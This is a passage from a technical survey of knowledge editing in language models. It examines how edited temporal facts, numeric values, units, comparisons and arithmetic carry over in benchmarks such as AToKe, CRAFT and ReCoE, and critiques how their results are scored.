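Some of the losses in AToKe may involve facts that GPT-J never knew well. *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter filter, keeping a case only if GPT-J correctly answered several wordings of the question about the old fact and failed every question about the new one. Only 144 of AToKe's 8,819 single edits passed. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy on old facts rises from 20% to 30% with the filter. They attribute both results to their own method, SPIKE, but the unfiltered figures are identical to those Yin and colleagues published for ROME with METO, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

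They also found that 83% of AToKe's cases are about which team somebody plays for. Their benchmark, MTKE, covers 44 relations, again with entities as objects, and gives dates to the year, month or day. After filtering, it has 467 cases in which the old and new facts have equally precise dates and 362 in which the precision differs, such as a year for the end of Joe Biden's term and a day for the start of Donald Trump's. The year alone isn't enough to determine who was president in early January 2025.

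SPIKE stores a vector for each edit in a table indexed by subject, relation and dates. When a question matches an entry, SPIKE adds that entry's vector to the model's activations. If no entry matches the exact date, it tries the month and then the year, and requires a closer match on the relation each time. If nothing matches, the original model answers.

With equally precise dates, SPIKE got 84% of new facts and 85% of old ones right on GPT-J. MEMIT with METO, the best METO variant for old facts, got 85% and 27%. With mixed precision, SPIKE fell to 76% and 81%, while MEMIT with METO got 86% and 30%. Much of SPIKE's advantage on old facts probably comes from leaving questions about earlier dates to the original model. The filter kept only old facts that GPT-J reliably knew, so an unedited model should score close to 100% on them, about 15 to 19 points higher than SPIKE did.

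Falling back from a day to a year would be risky for population figures. New York has a census count for April 2020 and a different estimate for July 2020, so a question about July could return the April figure.

### Two dates, one editing site

Locate-then-edit methods change what the model computes at the subject's name, so they have trouble with dated facts. If the year comes after the name, as in "The population of New York City in 1950 was", the key computed at the name is the same for every year.

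The key can depend on the date if the date comes first, but apparently not by much. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, compared Llama 3 8B's activations at the last token of the subject in prompts with old and new dates. In the layers that editing methods change, the cosine similarity was at least 0.97. (It is 1 for vectors that point the same way.) For any change ΔW to the weights,

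$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \le \|\Delta W\| \cdot \|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

where k_new and k_old are the keys under the two dates. If the keys are almost the same, the edit has almost the same effect for both dates. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no choice of optimizer or objective can overcome.

That claim is too strong, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length. Their own results also include a counterexample, in which AlphaEdit, with separate edits for the old and new facts, got GPT-J to produce both answers in 95% of cases. Either the small difference between the keys was enough to separate the two facts, or later layers selected the right answer.

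PRISM Edit relies on the later layers. It looks for one shift δ that makes the model give the new answer with the new date, the old answer with the old date, and the new answer when there is no date:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; L_{\text{new}} + 2L_{\text{old}} + 2L_{\text{no date}} + \Omega(\delta)$$

Each L is the usual loss on the answer's tokens, and Ω limits side effects and the size of the shift. These are the results on TimeConflict, a benchmark of real changes that Huang and colleagues took from Wikidata. The score is the percentage of cases where the generated text contained the right answer.

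| Method | Llama 3, both dates right | Llama 3, no date | GPT-J, both dates right | GPT-J, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| MEMIT | 4 | 15 | 28 | 32 |
| METO | 13 | 20 | 28 | 17 |
| AlphaEdit | 19 | 34 | 95 | 48 |
| PRISM Edit | 37 | 62 | 98 | 91 |

In most cases, Llama 3 did not give both the old and the new answer, even after editing with the best method. The unedited model gave the old answer only 16% of the time, so editing often had to add both facts instead of adding one and preserving the other.

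To test whether the later layers use the date, Huang and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the date in a PRISM-edited model. Doing this in layers 2 to 8 cut the share of cases with both dates right from 74% to 23%, while accuracy without a date stayed at 76%. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) traces this use of dates to particular attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Copying one head's value from a prompt where the model gave a year's fact with high confidence into a prompt where it confused that year could change the answer.

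All 24 relations in TimeConflict link entities, such as people and employers, and the tests use two dates per fact. But a city has a population for every year. One vector would have to make the model write a different numeral for each year, often with the same first digits, and nobody has tested how many numerals one vector can store.

### Dated numbers

Two other benchmarks do have numbers as objects. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents ParallelEvents, a set of invented events from 2030 to 2035 with facts such as (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots). New events add facts without contradicting old ones. The main results separate simple recall from multi-step questions, but they don't separate numbers from names.

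CRAFT is closer to the population example. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, built it from China's monthly official statistics and the accounts of 390 listed companies. A typical pair of edits gives China's M2 money supply as 2,854,031.56 for July 2023 and 3,033,060.78 for July 2024, in units of 100 million yuan. The edited model is then asked how much M2 rose between the two dates (179,029.22). It is also asked for the July 2022 and July 2025 figures, and those answers should be the same as before the edits.

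The table gives results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on the national statistics after a long series of edits. LoRA fine-tunes small added matrices. IKE puts the edit in the prompt with worked examples. LTE and KEDAS both retrieve stored edits and use a model trained to apply them. If a filter finds no relevant edit, KEDAS sends the question to the original model instead.

| Method | Edited values | Other years unchanged | Difference between years |
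|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 47.9 | 0.7 | 41.6 |
| ROME | 21.6 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| IKE | 99.8 | 5.5 | 43.0 |
| LTE | 97.9 | 5.4 | 68.6 |
| KEDAS | 99.8 | 100.0 | 81.2 |

These scores seem to give partial credit, perhaps for the share of correct tokens, rather than count only exactly correct numbers. The test set has 500 items per subset, so marking each difference right or wrong would give multiples of 0.2, and IKE's unrounded score of 43.03 isn't one. If the scores do give partial credit, a model could earn much of the score with a wrong number.

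KEDAS's perfect score for other years also means less than it seems, because most of the answers it left unchanged were probably wrong. Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B gave correct values for only 0.3% of the statistics in CRAFT, and presumably for few of those in neighbouring years. For a slowly changing quantity, keeping the answers for other years unchanged may even be the wrong goal. Someone who learns the money supply for 2023 and 2024 can make a better guess for 2025, but a model whose answer for 2025 improved in this way would lose points.

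### Dates as objects

In the temporal benchmarks, a date mostly marks when another fact was true. A date can also be the fact itself, as with a birth date. It then has a day, month and year, and an edit can change one of these in some answers but not in others.

An edit could change Albert Einstein's birth date from 14 March 1879 to 14 March 1889 without changing the dates of other events in his life.

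| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1879 | 1889 |
| Decade of birth | 1870s | 1880s |
| Day of the week | Friday | Thursday |
| Age at first wedding, January 1903 | 23 | 13 |
| Age when special relativity appeared, September 1905 | 26 | 16 |
| Age at death | 76 | 66 |
| Birthday | 14 March | 14 March |
| Date of death | 18 April 1955 | 18 April 1955 |

The ages follow only if the other dates stay fixed. A model that moved the death to 1965 would also be consistent, with an age at death of 76, but the edit does not require this, so a test should normally count it as an unwanted change. This is a real risk, because Heinzerling and Inui's shifts along the birth-year direction also moved the death year. A wedding at 13 is implausible, but the edit does not determine whether the wedding date should change.

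The two dates differ by one digit. If a model tokenizes each digit separately and we ignore spaces, "14 March 1889" has seven tokens, and the unedited model could get six of them right under teacher forcing.

When the date is written as 18890314, Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into 188 · 903 · 14, so the middle token combines the last digit of the year with the month. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) measured how much tokenizers split dates this way and found that more splitting generally went with worse reasoning about dates, with drops of up to 10 points for unusual dates. But Qwen2.5 7B, whose tokenizer splits dates more than Llama 3's, averaged 57% on the paper's tasks against 50% for Llama 3.1 8B, so splitting is only part of the explanation. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that splitting was a major obstacle in languages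 with little training data but mattered much less in English, German and Chinese.

A model can learn a person's full birth date and still struggle to give the year alone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found this in *Physics of Language Models*, where they trained small models on invented biographies with birth dates such as "October 2, 1996". They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. They conclude that the models had to write the month and day before they could produce the year. They trained these facts into the models instead of editing them, but an edit that teaches only the full date might have the same weakness, and the model might still give the old year when asked only for the year.

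No published test seems to measure whether editing a person's birth date in a model also changes the age or decade the model gives. Such a test would need to control for arithmetic errors. Bhatia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether two differently written dates were the same in 90% of cases, but got only 35% of date calculations right. If an edited model gives the wrong age, the tester should ask the unedited model the same question with the new birth date in the prompt. If that answer is also wrong, the edit may not be the cause.

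## Whether an edited value carries over to other units and number formats

The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. After an edit that changes this to 350 metres, a model should also give the height as about 1,148 feet, 0.35 kilometres or "three hundred and fifty metres", depending on how someone asks. These answers require only arithmetic and a fixed conversion factor, not other facts about the tower, so carrying the edit over to them should be one of the easier kinds of propagation.

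An edited model can give the wrong height in feet for two reasons. First, it may have memorized "1,083 feet". Texts about the tower often give both figures, so a model can learn each one without calculating it from the other. Editing the height in metres would then leave the figure in feet unchanged. Second, the model may recall the new value of 350 metres but convert it wrongly. Multiplying by 3 gives 1,050 feet, which is lower than the tower's old height, and skipping the conversion gives "350 feet". Locate-then-edit methods seem especially prone to that last error because they tie the new digits to the subject's name.

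An answer of 1,083 feet is ambiguous. The model could have recalled the old figure in feet directly, or the word "feet" could have led it to recall the old 330 metres and convert that correctly. Asking for both units at once helps to separate these explanations, since "350 metres (1,083 feet)" would suggest that the model stores the figure in feet separately.

### Editing tests stay in one unit

No editing study seems to test whether a model can give its new value in another unit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists no such test among the criteria of RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. The listed criteria cover logical consequences, two-step questions, other names for the subject, unrelated facts, and other valid objects of the same relation.

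The closest benchmark to a test of this is *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It contains 311,142 edits drawn from Wikidata, of which 29,211 (9%) have a quantity as the object. One gives the diameter of the Helen Sawyer Hogg Telescope as 0.61 metre. UniEdit also tests aliases of the object, which none of the ten other benchmarks in its comparison does. For example, after an edit that names Hugo Distler as a composer, "August Hugo Distler" should be among the model's likely answers. But this test would not cover 61 centimetres or 24 inches, because the aliases come from Wikidata's entries for entities, and a quantity has no entry of its own.

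The best available evidence on whether an edited value carries over to other units comes from unedited models. A model that often fails to convert values it already knows will probably do no better with an edited one, and it could do worse. An unedited model can recall a famous building's height in feet, but if an edit changes the height to an invented 350 metres, the model has no memorized figure in feet that matches.

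### Known facts in other units

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for GDP per person in 148 countries, food prices by weight, and distances between cities, each in different units. When not told which unit to use, the models mostly used the conventional one. They gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time and always gave distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan in kilometres.

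Bui and colleagues then named a unit in the question and scored the answers by their average percentage error, capped at 100% for each answer:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(\left|\frac{\hat{y}_i - y_i}{y_i}\right|,\ 1\right)\right)$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer and y the correct value, both in the same unit. The table gives scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

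| Fact | Usual unit | Another common unit | A rarer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | US dollars: 72 | Euros: 62 | Sudanese pounds: 3 |
| Food prices outside the US | Per kilogram: 57 | Per pound: 29 | Per troy pound: 6 |
| Distances in the four countries | Kilometres: 75 | Miles: 71 | Japanese ken: 0.3 |
| Distances in the US | Miles: 95 | Kilometres: 91 | Japanese ken: 0.3 |

The usual unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. Llama may often have skipped the conversion to ken, a unit of about 1.8 metres. A model that wrote the number of kilometres and called it ken would score 0.2, though any answer that is far too small scores about the same. Asking in the language that matches the unit didn't solve the problem. When Bui and colleagues asked in Korean, Llama's score for GDP in won was still 38 points below its score in dollars.

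The loss between kilometres and miles is small, so it may also be small between metres and feet, another common pair. But a score of 71 means an average error of 29%, and the edit to the Eiffel Tower changes its height by only 6%, from 330 to 350 metres. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model could convert 350 metres to feet precisely enough to distinguish it from 330 metres.

Bui and colleagues describe the task as three steps: recall the fact in the usual unit, recall the conversion rate, and calculate. Models did much better when they wrote these steps out. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, switching from dollars to other currencies lowered the score by 72% when they answered directly, but caused no loss when they explained their reasoning first. For distances in the four countries, explaining first reduced the loss from 58% to 4%. Smaller models still lost 42%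 on those distances with an explanation. The explanations also raised the cost of an answer by roughly 200% to 300%.

When the models explained a currency conversion, they started from US dollars in 91% of cases. If an edited model converted heights in a similar way, starting from metres, it would write "350 metres" and multiply to get feet, so the edit would carry over without changing any memorized figure in feet. This is a reason to edit a value in the unit the model normally uses. If someone edited only the height in feet, a model that starts from metres could convert the old 330 and still give the old height.

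### The same problem in different forms

Recall and conversion are hard to separate in these results, because a model that doesn't know a country's GDP will get it wrong in any currency. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) removed the need for recall by putting all the numbers in the question. A program generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers, such as the total length of several boards, and rewrote some of their quantities in equivalent forms. It made 1,000 rewritten prompts for each of five changes: decimals to fractions (0.5 to 1/2), decimals to percentages, digits to words, ordinary numbers to scientific notation, and units to smaller units (2 metres to 200 centimetres). With the originals, the total was 8,600 prompts.

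Atta-Duncan ran them on five systems, two of which were the same Qwen model stored at different precisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Under "Every form", a problem counts as solved only if the system answered the original and all its rewritten versions correctly.

| System | Original | Every form | Fractions | Percentages | Words | Scientific notation | Smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
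| Qwen3.5 4B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 88.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 69.9 |

Answers that agreed in every form were almost always right, and at most 0.3% of problems got the same wrong answer in every form. Number words caused hardly any trouble, so "three hundred and fifty metres" is probably the easiest of the Eiffel Tower variants. However, the number words tested were in the question and only covered two to twelve.

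The scores for scientific notation depend heavily on the grader. Atta-Duncan's original grader accepted "1.494e4" but rejected "1.494 × 10^4", and it marked only 0.5% to 34.7% of the systems' answers correct. The table uses a second round of grading that accepts both formats. Most of the remaining failures of the two larger Qwen systems were answers that reached the length limit.

Mistral does make mistakes with units, though. It got 301 of the 1,000 converted problems wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by an exact power of ten. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards that are 330 centimetres each. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

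Atta-Duncan suggests that the model often carries the number over from the smaller unit like this. That can explain the 70 answers that were off by a factor of 100 and the 99 that were off by 1,000, but not the 96 that were off by 10, since none of the unit pairs in the test differ by that factor. Those must involve some other error, such as a misplaced decimal point. The errors were concentrated in two of the four kinds of problem with unit changes. Mistral got 98% right when it had to add volumes but only 44% when it had to multiply a length.

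Mistral's typical answer to these problems was 11 tokens long. The Qwen systems, which got nearly all the problems right, typically used 168 to 205 tokens. This fits Bui and colleagues' finding that writing out the steps helps, though the models differ in many other ways.

Disagreement between forms was a poor sign of a wrong answer. On a subset of 120 problems, Atta-Duncan asked each question in three forms and took the majority answer. Across the five systems, the forms disagreed 122 times, and the majority answer was wrong in only one of those cases. Similarly, a wrong height in feet doesn't show that an edit failed. The tester would need to run the same check on the unedited model, as for ages after a birth-date edit.

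These problems are simpler than the Eiffel Tower test in one respect, because the model never has to recall a value. They also rewrite the quantities in the question, while the requested unit stays the same.

The separators and script of a numeral can matter too. For example, New York's population is written 8,804,190 in English but 8.804.190 in German. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 336 calculations in different number formats and in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. Four large models could usually convert a numeral from another script into ordinary digits, with average accuracies from 77% to 92%, but when they had to calculate with such numerals directly, accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average. Giving them a list that matched each digit to its ordinary form helped most.

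### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki and colleagues looked inside models to see how they combine a numeral with its unit. They asked which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on what they call the Quantity Margin:

$$QM = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numerals, and s(u) is the size of a unit relative to a base unit. With metres as the base and logarithms to base 10,

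$$QM = \log 110 - \log 1.2 + \log 0.01 - \log 1 \approx -0.04$$

The result is negative, so the second quantity, 1.2 m, is larger. The comparison is hard because the result is close to zero. On 5,000 comparisons per setting, all seven models were accurate when the result was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close, especially within 0.2 of zero, where one quantity is less than 1.6 times the other. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

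Changing the Eiffel Tower's height from 330 to 350 metres falls well inside this difficult range, because it moves the margin by only 0.026. The edit would change the correct answer to "Is the tower taller than 1,100 feet (335 metres)?" from no to yes, but both heights are so close to the threshold that even an unedited model given the figures might answer wrongly for either one.

Errors near zero could come from an exact conversion with some noise. To test this, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear models, called surrogates, to predict how strongly a language model preferred one answer over the other. Each surrogate used different information about the two quantities. These are the values of R² for Qwen3 4B on metric lengths, where 1 is a perfect prediction:

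| Input to the surrogate | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities converted to a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact difference between numerals and between units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Rough size of both differences | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| All these rough cues and others | 0.89 | 0.69 |

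The last column is the most informative. In close comparisons between different metric units, the larger numeral always comes with the smaller unit, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. Knowing which side has the larger numeral helps a great deal in predicting the model's preference. It would hardly help if the model converted both quantities and made random errors, so the mistakes seem to come from rough cues that favor opposite answers. The result held across models and sets of units.

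Sasaki and colleagues then changed the activations, using a method that learns which part of an activation carries a given variable. They replaced the part for the difference between numerals with the same part from a second prompt, and the part for the difference between units with the same part from a third. The model's answer should then match the new combination. In Qwen3 4B, the effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the answer matched in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and training run, compared with 50% by chance. Swapping the two quantities' converted sizes instead also worked better than chance, but less well.

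This experiment supports separate representations of numeral and unit more than it supports rough cues. The researchers predicted the new answer from the exact sum of the two differences, called the Quantity Margin, which always gives the correct answer. The case for rough cues depends mainly on the surrogates.

### One stored height or several

If a model stored the tower's height as a single size, independent of any unit, editing that size would change the answers in every unit. Conversion would be simple on a logarithmic scale, which many models seem to use for numbers, because going from metres to feet adds the same constant to the logarithm of every height.

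The results of Sasaki and colleagues give reason to doubt that an edited value carries over to other units. Even when both quantities are in the prompt, the models don't seem to compare them mainly by converting each to a common scale. They keep the numeral and the unit at least partly separate until the comparison. An edit that makes "350" more likely before "metres" therefore need not change the numeral before "feet".

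The evidence is indirect, however, because a model may represent a height recalled from its weights differently from one read in a prompt. Sasaki and colleagues also say that their account doesn't identify the exact mechanism, and that linear surrogates could miss more complex strategies. They mostly studied short, direct answers. In the examples they looked at from a version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before answering, the model often converted units explicitly. For example, it turned 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

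When Heinzerling and Inui shifted Zittau's population in a model, however, its answer switched from digits to "million", which looks more like a change in magnitude than in a memorized string. A researcher could run a similar experiment on the Eiffel Tower by shifting the activation at its name along a direction for height, then asking for the height in metres and in feet. If both answers changed by about the same factor, a single stored height would be the simplest explanation.

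### Which rounded answers agree

A foot is exactly 0.3048 metres, so 350 metres is 1,148.2939… feet. Any decimal answer in feet is therefore rounded, and whether it agrees with the edit depends on how precisely the 350 metres was specified. Answers from 1,146.7 to 1,149.9 feet agree if the value was given to the nearest metre, and answers from 1,132 to 1,165 feet agree if it was given to the nearest ten metres.

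| Answer | In metres | Agrees to the nearest metre | Agrees to the nearest ten metres | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,148 feet | 349.91 | yes | yes | Correct conversion |
| 1,150 feet | 350.52 | no | yes | Correct conversion, then rounding |
| 1,155 feet | 352.04 | no | yes | Conversion at 3.3 feet per metre |
| 1,100 feet | 335.28 | no | no | Either height, rounded to the nearest hundred |
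| 1,083 feet | 330.10 | no | no | Old height |
| 1,050 feet | 320.04 | no | no | Conversion at 3 feet per metre |
| 350 feet | 106.68 | no | no | No conversion |

An answer of 1,100 feet is the hardest to grade. Both 1,148 and 1,083 round to it, so it doesn't show whether the edit carried over. An answer of 1,050 feet could mislead a grader that only checks which height is closer. It is closer to the old height, but the model may have recalled the new one and converted it badly.

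The scoring methods in these studies would not work well for this test. Atta-Duncan required exact equality, which is reasonable when every conversion is a power of ten but would reject any decimal answer in feet. Sasaki and colleagues avoided rounding by having the model repeat one of two quantities from the prompt. Bui and colleagues used a percentage score that accepts rounded answers, but it is far too lenient for such a small edit because it would give the old height in feet 94 points out of 100.

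The accepted range must exclude the old value. A grader could treat each answer as a range based on its apparent precision. "1,150 feet" would cover 1,145 to 1,155, which includes the new height but not the old one, so it would pass. "1,100 feet" would cover 1,050 to 1,150, which includes both, so the grader would mark it as inconclusive and ask for a more precise figure. A larger edit would avoid most of these problems. If the new height were 500 metres, or about 1,640 feet, even an answer rounded to the nearest hundred feet would show which height the model had used.

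Some sentences describe a quantity without giving an exact number. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether language models can revise a scientific manuscript after one of its numbers changes. In one example, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so the phrase "a few hundred items" is no longer right. The models fixed nearly all the sentences that repeated the old number, but only 15% to 71% of those that described it indirectly, depending on the system. These models had the new number in the prompt, whereas an edited model would also have to recall it.

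## Whether an edited value carries over to comparisons, rankings and arithmetic

Suppose cities A, B and C have 900,000, 750,000 and 600,000 people, and an edit changes C's population to 800,000. Converting that figure to another unit takes only a fixed factor, but ranking C or adding it to a total also takes the populations of the other cities. If A and B keep their old figures, the edit has these consequences:

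| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest city | A | A |
| Rank of B | second | third |
| Rank of C | third | second |
| Is C larger than B? | no | yes |
| Is C larger than A? | no | no |
| How many more people A has than C | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 2.25 million | 2.45 million |
| C's share of the total | 26.7% | 32.7% |
| B's share | 33.3% | 30.6% |
| A's share | 40.0% | 36.7% |

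B drops to third place and A's share falls by more than three percentage points, although the edit changed only C's population. A model that updates only some of these values can contradict itself. If it divides C's new population by the old total, it gets a share of 35.6%, and adding the old shares of A and B brings the sum to 109%.

Only the comparison between B and C tests the edit, because B's population lies between C's old and new values. But any value for C between 750,000 and 900,000 gives the right ranking, so a model could pass with only a rough estimate of C's new population. To get a total of 2.45 million, the model needs a value for C that is accurate to within about 5,000, as well as the right figures for A and B.

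### What the edit leaves open

The table assumes that A and B stay the same. In general, the changes in the three populations have to add up to the change in their total T:

$$\Delta A + \Delta B + \Delta C = \Delta T$$

The edit sets ΔC to 200,000 and doesn't specify the other three changes. If A and B stay fixed, the total rises to 2.45 million. But the model may have memorized the total as a separate fact. If the total has to stay at 2.25 million, A and B must lose 200,000 people between them, and, as with New York's boroughs, the edit doesn't determine how many each loses.

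The same problem arises with a national total. Suppose the country has 5 million people before the edit. If the edit corrects an undercount, the country probably has 5.2 million people and C's share of them is 15.4%. If 200,000 people moved to C from the countryside, the country still has 5 million and C's share is 16%. A triple contains the new number but not the reason for the change, so a fair test has to specify which figures stay fixed or leave such questions out.

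### Six kinds of question in ReCoE

In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) built the ReCoE benchmark, the first broad test of such consequences. It has 5,037 questions of six kinds. The last column counts the short statements an editor has to teach the model so that the new answers become true.

| Kind | Example | Questions | Edited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | The largest city in British Columbia (Vancouver) | 1,172 | 7,248 |
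| Comparative | A distilled spirit with an alcohol content of at most 35 (Mekhong) | 1,171 | 7,218 |
| Sorting | Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle, from small to large | 1,041 | 6,128 |
| Counting | Beethoven's symphonies (9) | 643 | 1,309 |
| Aggregation | States and provinces in the US, Canada and Mexico together (92) | 509 | 506 |
| Subtraction | How many more provinces Mexico has than Canada (22) | 501 | 533 |

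Some questions came from existing collections, and the language model Claude wrote most of the others. Claude also chose a false answer for each question and wrote the facts behind both answers, which an automatic step checked against Wikipedia.

For superlative, comparative and sorting questions, Hua and colleagues made the false answer true by swapping the subjects of the underlying facts. For example, the Chicago Blackhawks have won ice hockey's Stanley Cup six times and the Pittsburgh Penguins five times. The dataset swaps these totals, making the Penguins the more successful team.

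Swapping two different values always changes the order, and it leaves no doubt about what else should change because the set of figures stays the same. If B and C swapped populations, C would move up to second place. The total would still be 2.25 million, so a swap can't test whether the model updates a total. Both edits also have to work. If C took B's figure but B kept its own, both cities would have 750,000 people.

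One quantity can appear in many comparisons, and each may require a different false value. In the dataset, making the Amazon longer than the Nile meant changing its length to 4,132 miles, while making it shorter than the Yellow River meant changing it to 3,395 miles. When edits conflicted like this, Hua and colleagues kept one question at random and dropped the others.

For counting, aggregation and subtraction questions, Claude instead picked a number close to the true answer and changed the facts to fit it. For example, to get 93 states and provinces instead of 92, it would have to add one to any of the three countries, and the new total doesn't determine which. Aggregation and subtraction questions have about one edited fact each, so most of them probably combine an edited count with an unedited one already in the model, as with the three cities.

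Only part of ReCoE tests edited quantities. Aggregation and subtraction questions always do. Counting questions have numeric answers, but the edited fact often states the answer already, so they test recall more than calculation. The other three kinds of question mix quantities, such as river lengths and Stanley Cup wins, with other facts. The one superlative question that the paper prints in full asks which celebrity Brody Jenner dated last, and the edit swaps two women's names. In the paper's sorting example, Claude's facts about "city size" give a population for Toronto and an area for Victoria. Hua and colleagues do not report scores for quantities separately. The counts in their examples have at most two digits, so even the arithmetic questions show little about longer numbers.

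### Results for facts in the prompt, QLoRA and MEMIT

Hua and colleagues tested Tülu, a family of instruction-following models built on Llama, at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They compared MEMIT with QLoRA, a memory-efficient form of fine-tuning, and with putting the false facts before the question in the prompt, which does not change the weights. Researchers often treat the prompting result as the upper limit for editing methods. The score is the percentage of answers that change from the correct answer to the intended false one. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's scores when it reasons step by step, along with its accuracy on the original questions.

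| Kind | Correct before editing | Facts in prompt | QLoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | 30.9 | 71.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Comparative | 62.6 | 66.3 | 30.8 | 18.7 |
| Sorting | 16.0 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Counting | 43.2 | 60.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Aggregation | 26.5 | 25.9 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Subtraction | 31.5 | 25.3 | 7.0 | 5.1 |

The aggregation scores are based on few questions. Before editing, the model answered 135 of 509 questions correctly (26.5%). The three scores correspond to 35, 5 and 1 of those 135, so they seem to cover only questions that the model could answer with the original facts.

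The comparative scores are harder to interpret because a model can get many of these questions right by guessing between two names. When the same model answered without reasoning, MEMIT scored 41.5% on comparative questions and at most 12% on every other kind. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the 41.5% is weak evidence that the edits worked.

### Editing, recall and coherence

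To find out where the edited models fail, Hua and colleagues split the probability of the right answer into two factors:

$$P'(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = P'(\text{facts} \mid \text{question}) \times P'(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{facts})$$

P′ is the edited model, and "facts" and "answer" are the false ones it should have learned. The first factor measures recall, which depends on whether the edit worked. The second measures coherence, meaning whether the model draws the conclusion that follows from the facts it recalls.

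The edits were checked with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. An edit succeeded if the false statements then had lower perplexity than the true ones, by a wider margin than before. QLoRA succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases on average, depending on model size, and MEMIT in 45% to 48%. MEMIT also raised the average perplexity of the true facts from 15 to 148 in the 7-billion-parameter model, so it had damaged the model more generally. Perplexity rose much less for aggregation (from 16 to 35), which has 506 edited facts, than for comparison (from 12 to 272), which has 7,218. MEMIT may therefore have done poorly partly because it had to write so many facts, and a single edit could do better.

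For recall, Claude read the edited models' reasoning and judged whether it was related to an edited fact, meaning it covered the same matter, and whether it was consistent with the fact, meaning it gave the same value. If an edit makes Ben Nevis 2,000 metres high, reasoning that gives the real height of 1,345 metres is related but not consistent. After QLoRA, the reasoning was mostly related to the edited facts, but much of it was inconsistent with them. MEMIT did worse on both measures.

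Reasoning is coherent if the final answer follows from the facts the model states, even if those facts are wrong. For example, a reply is incoherent if it gives Snowdon's height as 1,085 metres and Ben Nevis's as 1,345 metres, then denies that Ben Nevis is taller. The 13-billion-parameter model's reasoning was coherent in 90% of cases before editing, 87% after QLoRA and 15% after MEMIT, which left little coherent reasoning to analyse.

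QLoRA's results are more informative because only one step failed. On aggregation questions, the edits worked in 90% of cases and the reasoning was coherent in 87%, but only 3.7% of the answers were right. Most of the wrong answers must have come from the step between editing and reasoning, when the model had to recall the edited count while working on a different question.

### Training on background stories

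In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) used ReCoE to test an approach designed to fix this. They argue that a model learns to use a new fact only if its training includes problems that require that fact.

Their method has three steps. Another model, Gemini 3, first turns the fact into a short news report that explains how it came about. For a new chief executive of McDonald's, the report might describe the board's decision. The model to be edited then writes questions that combine the new fact with something it already knows, such as the slogan of the company that this person leads. Finally, one copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in view. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, in most cases without seeing the story:

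$$\min_{\theta'} \; D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

Here c is the story, q the question, r the reply, and θ and θ′ the weights of the teacher and student. The student doesn't see the story, so it can match the teacher only if its weights contain the relevant information. On ReCoE, training Qwen3 32B this way took about 25 questions and 0.1 GPU-hours per fact.

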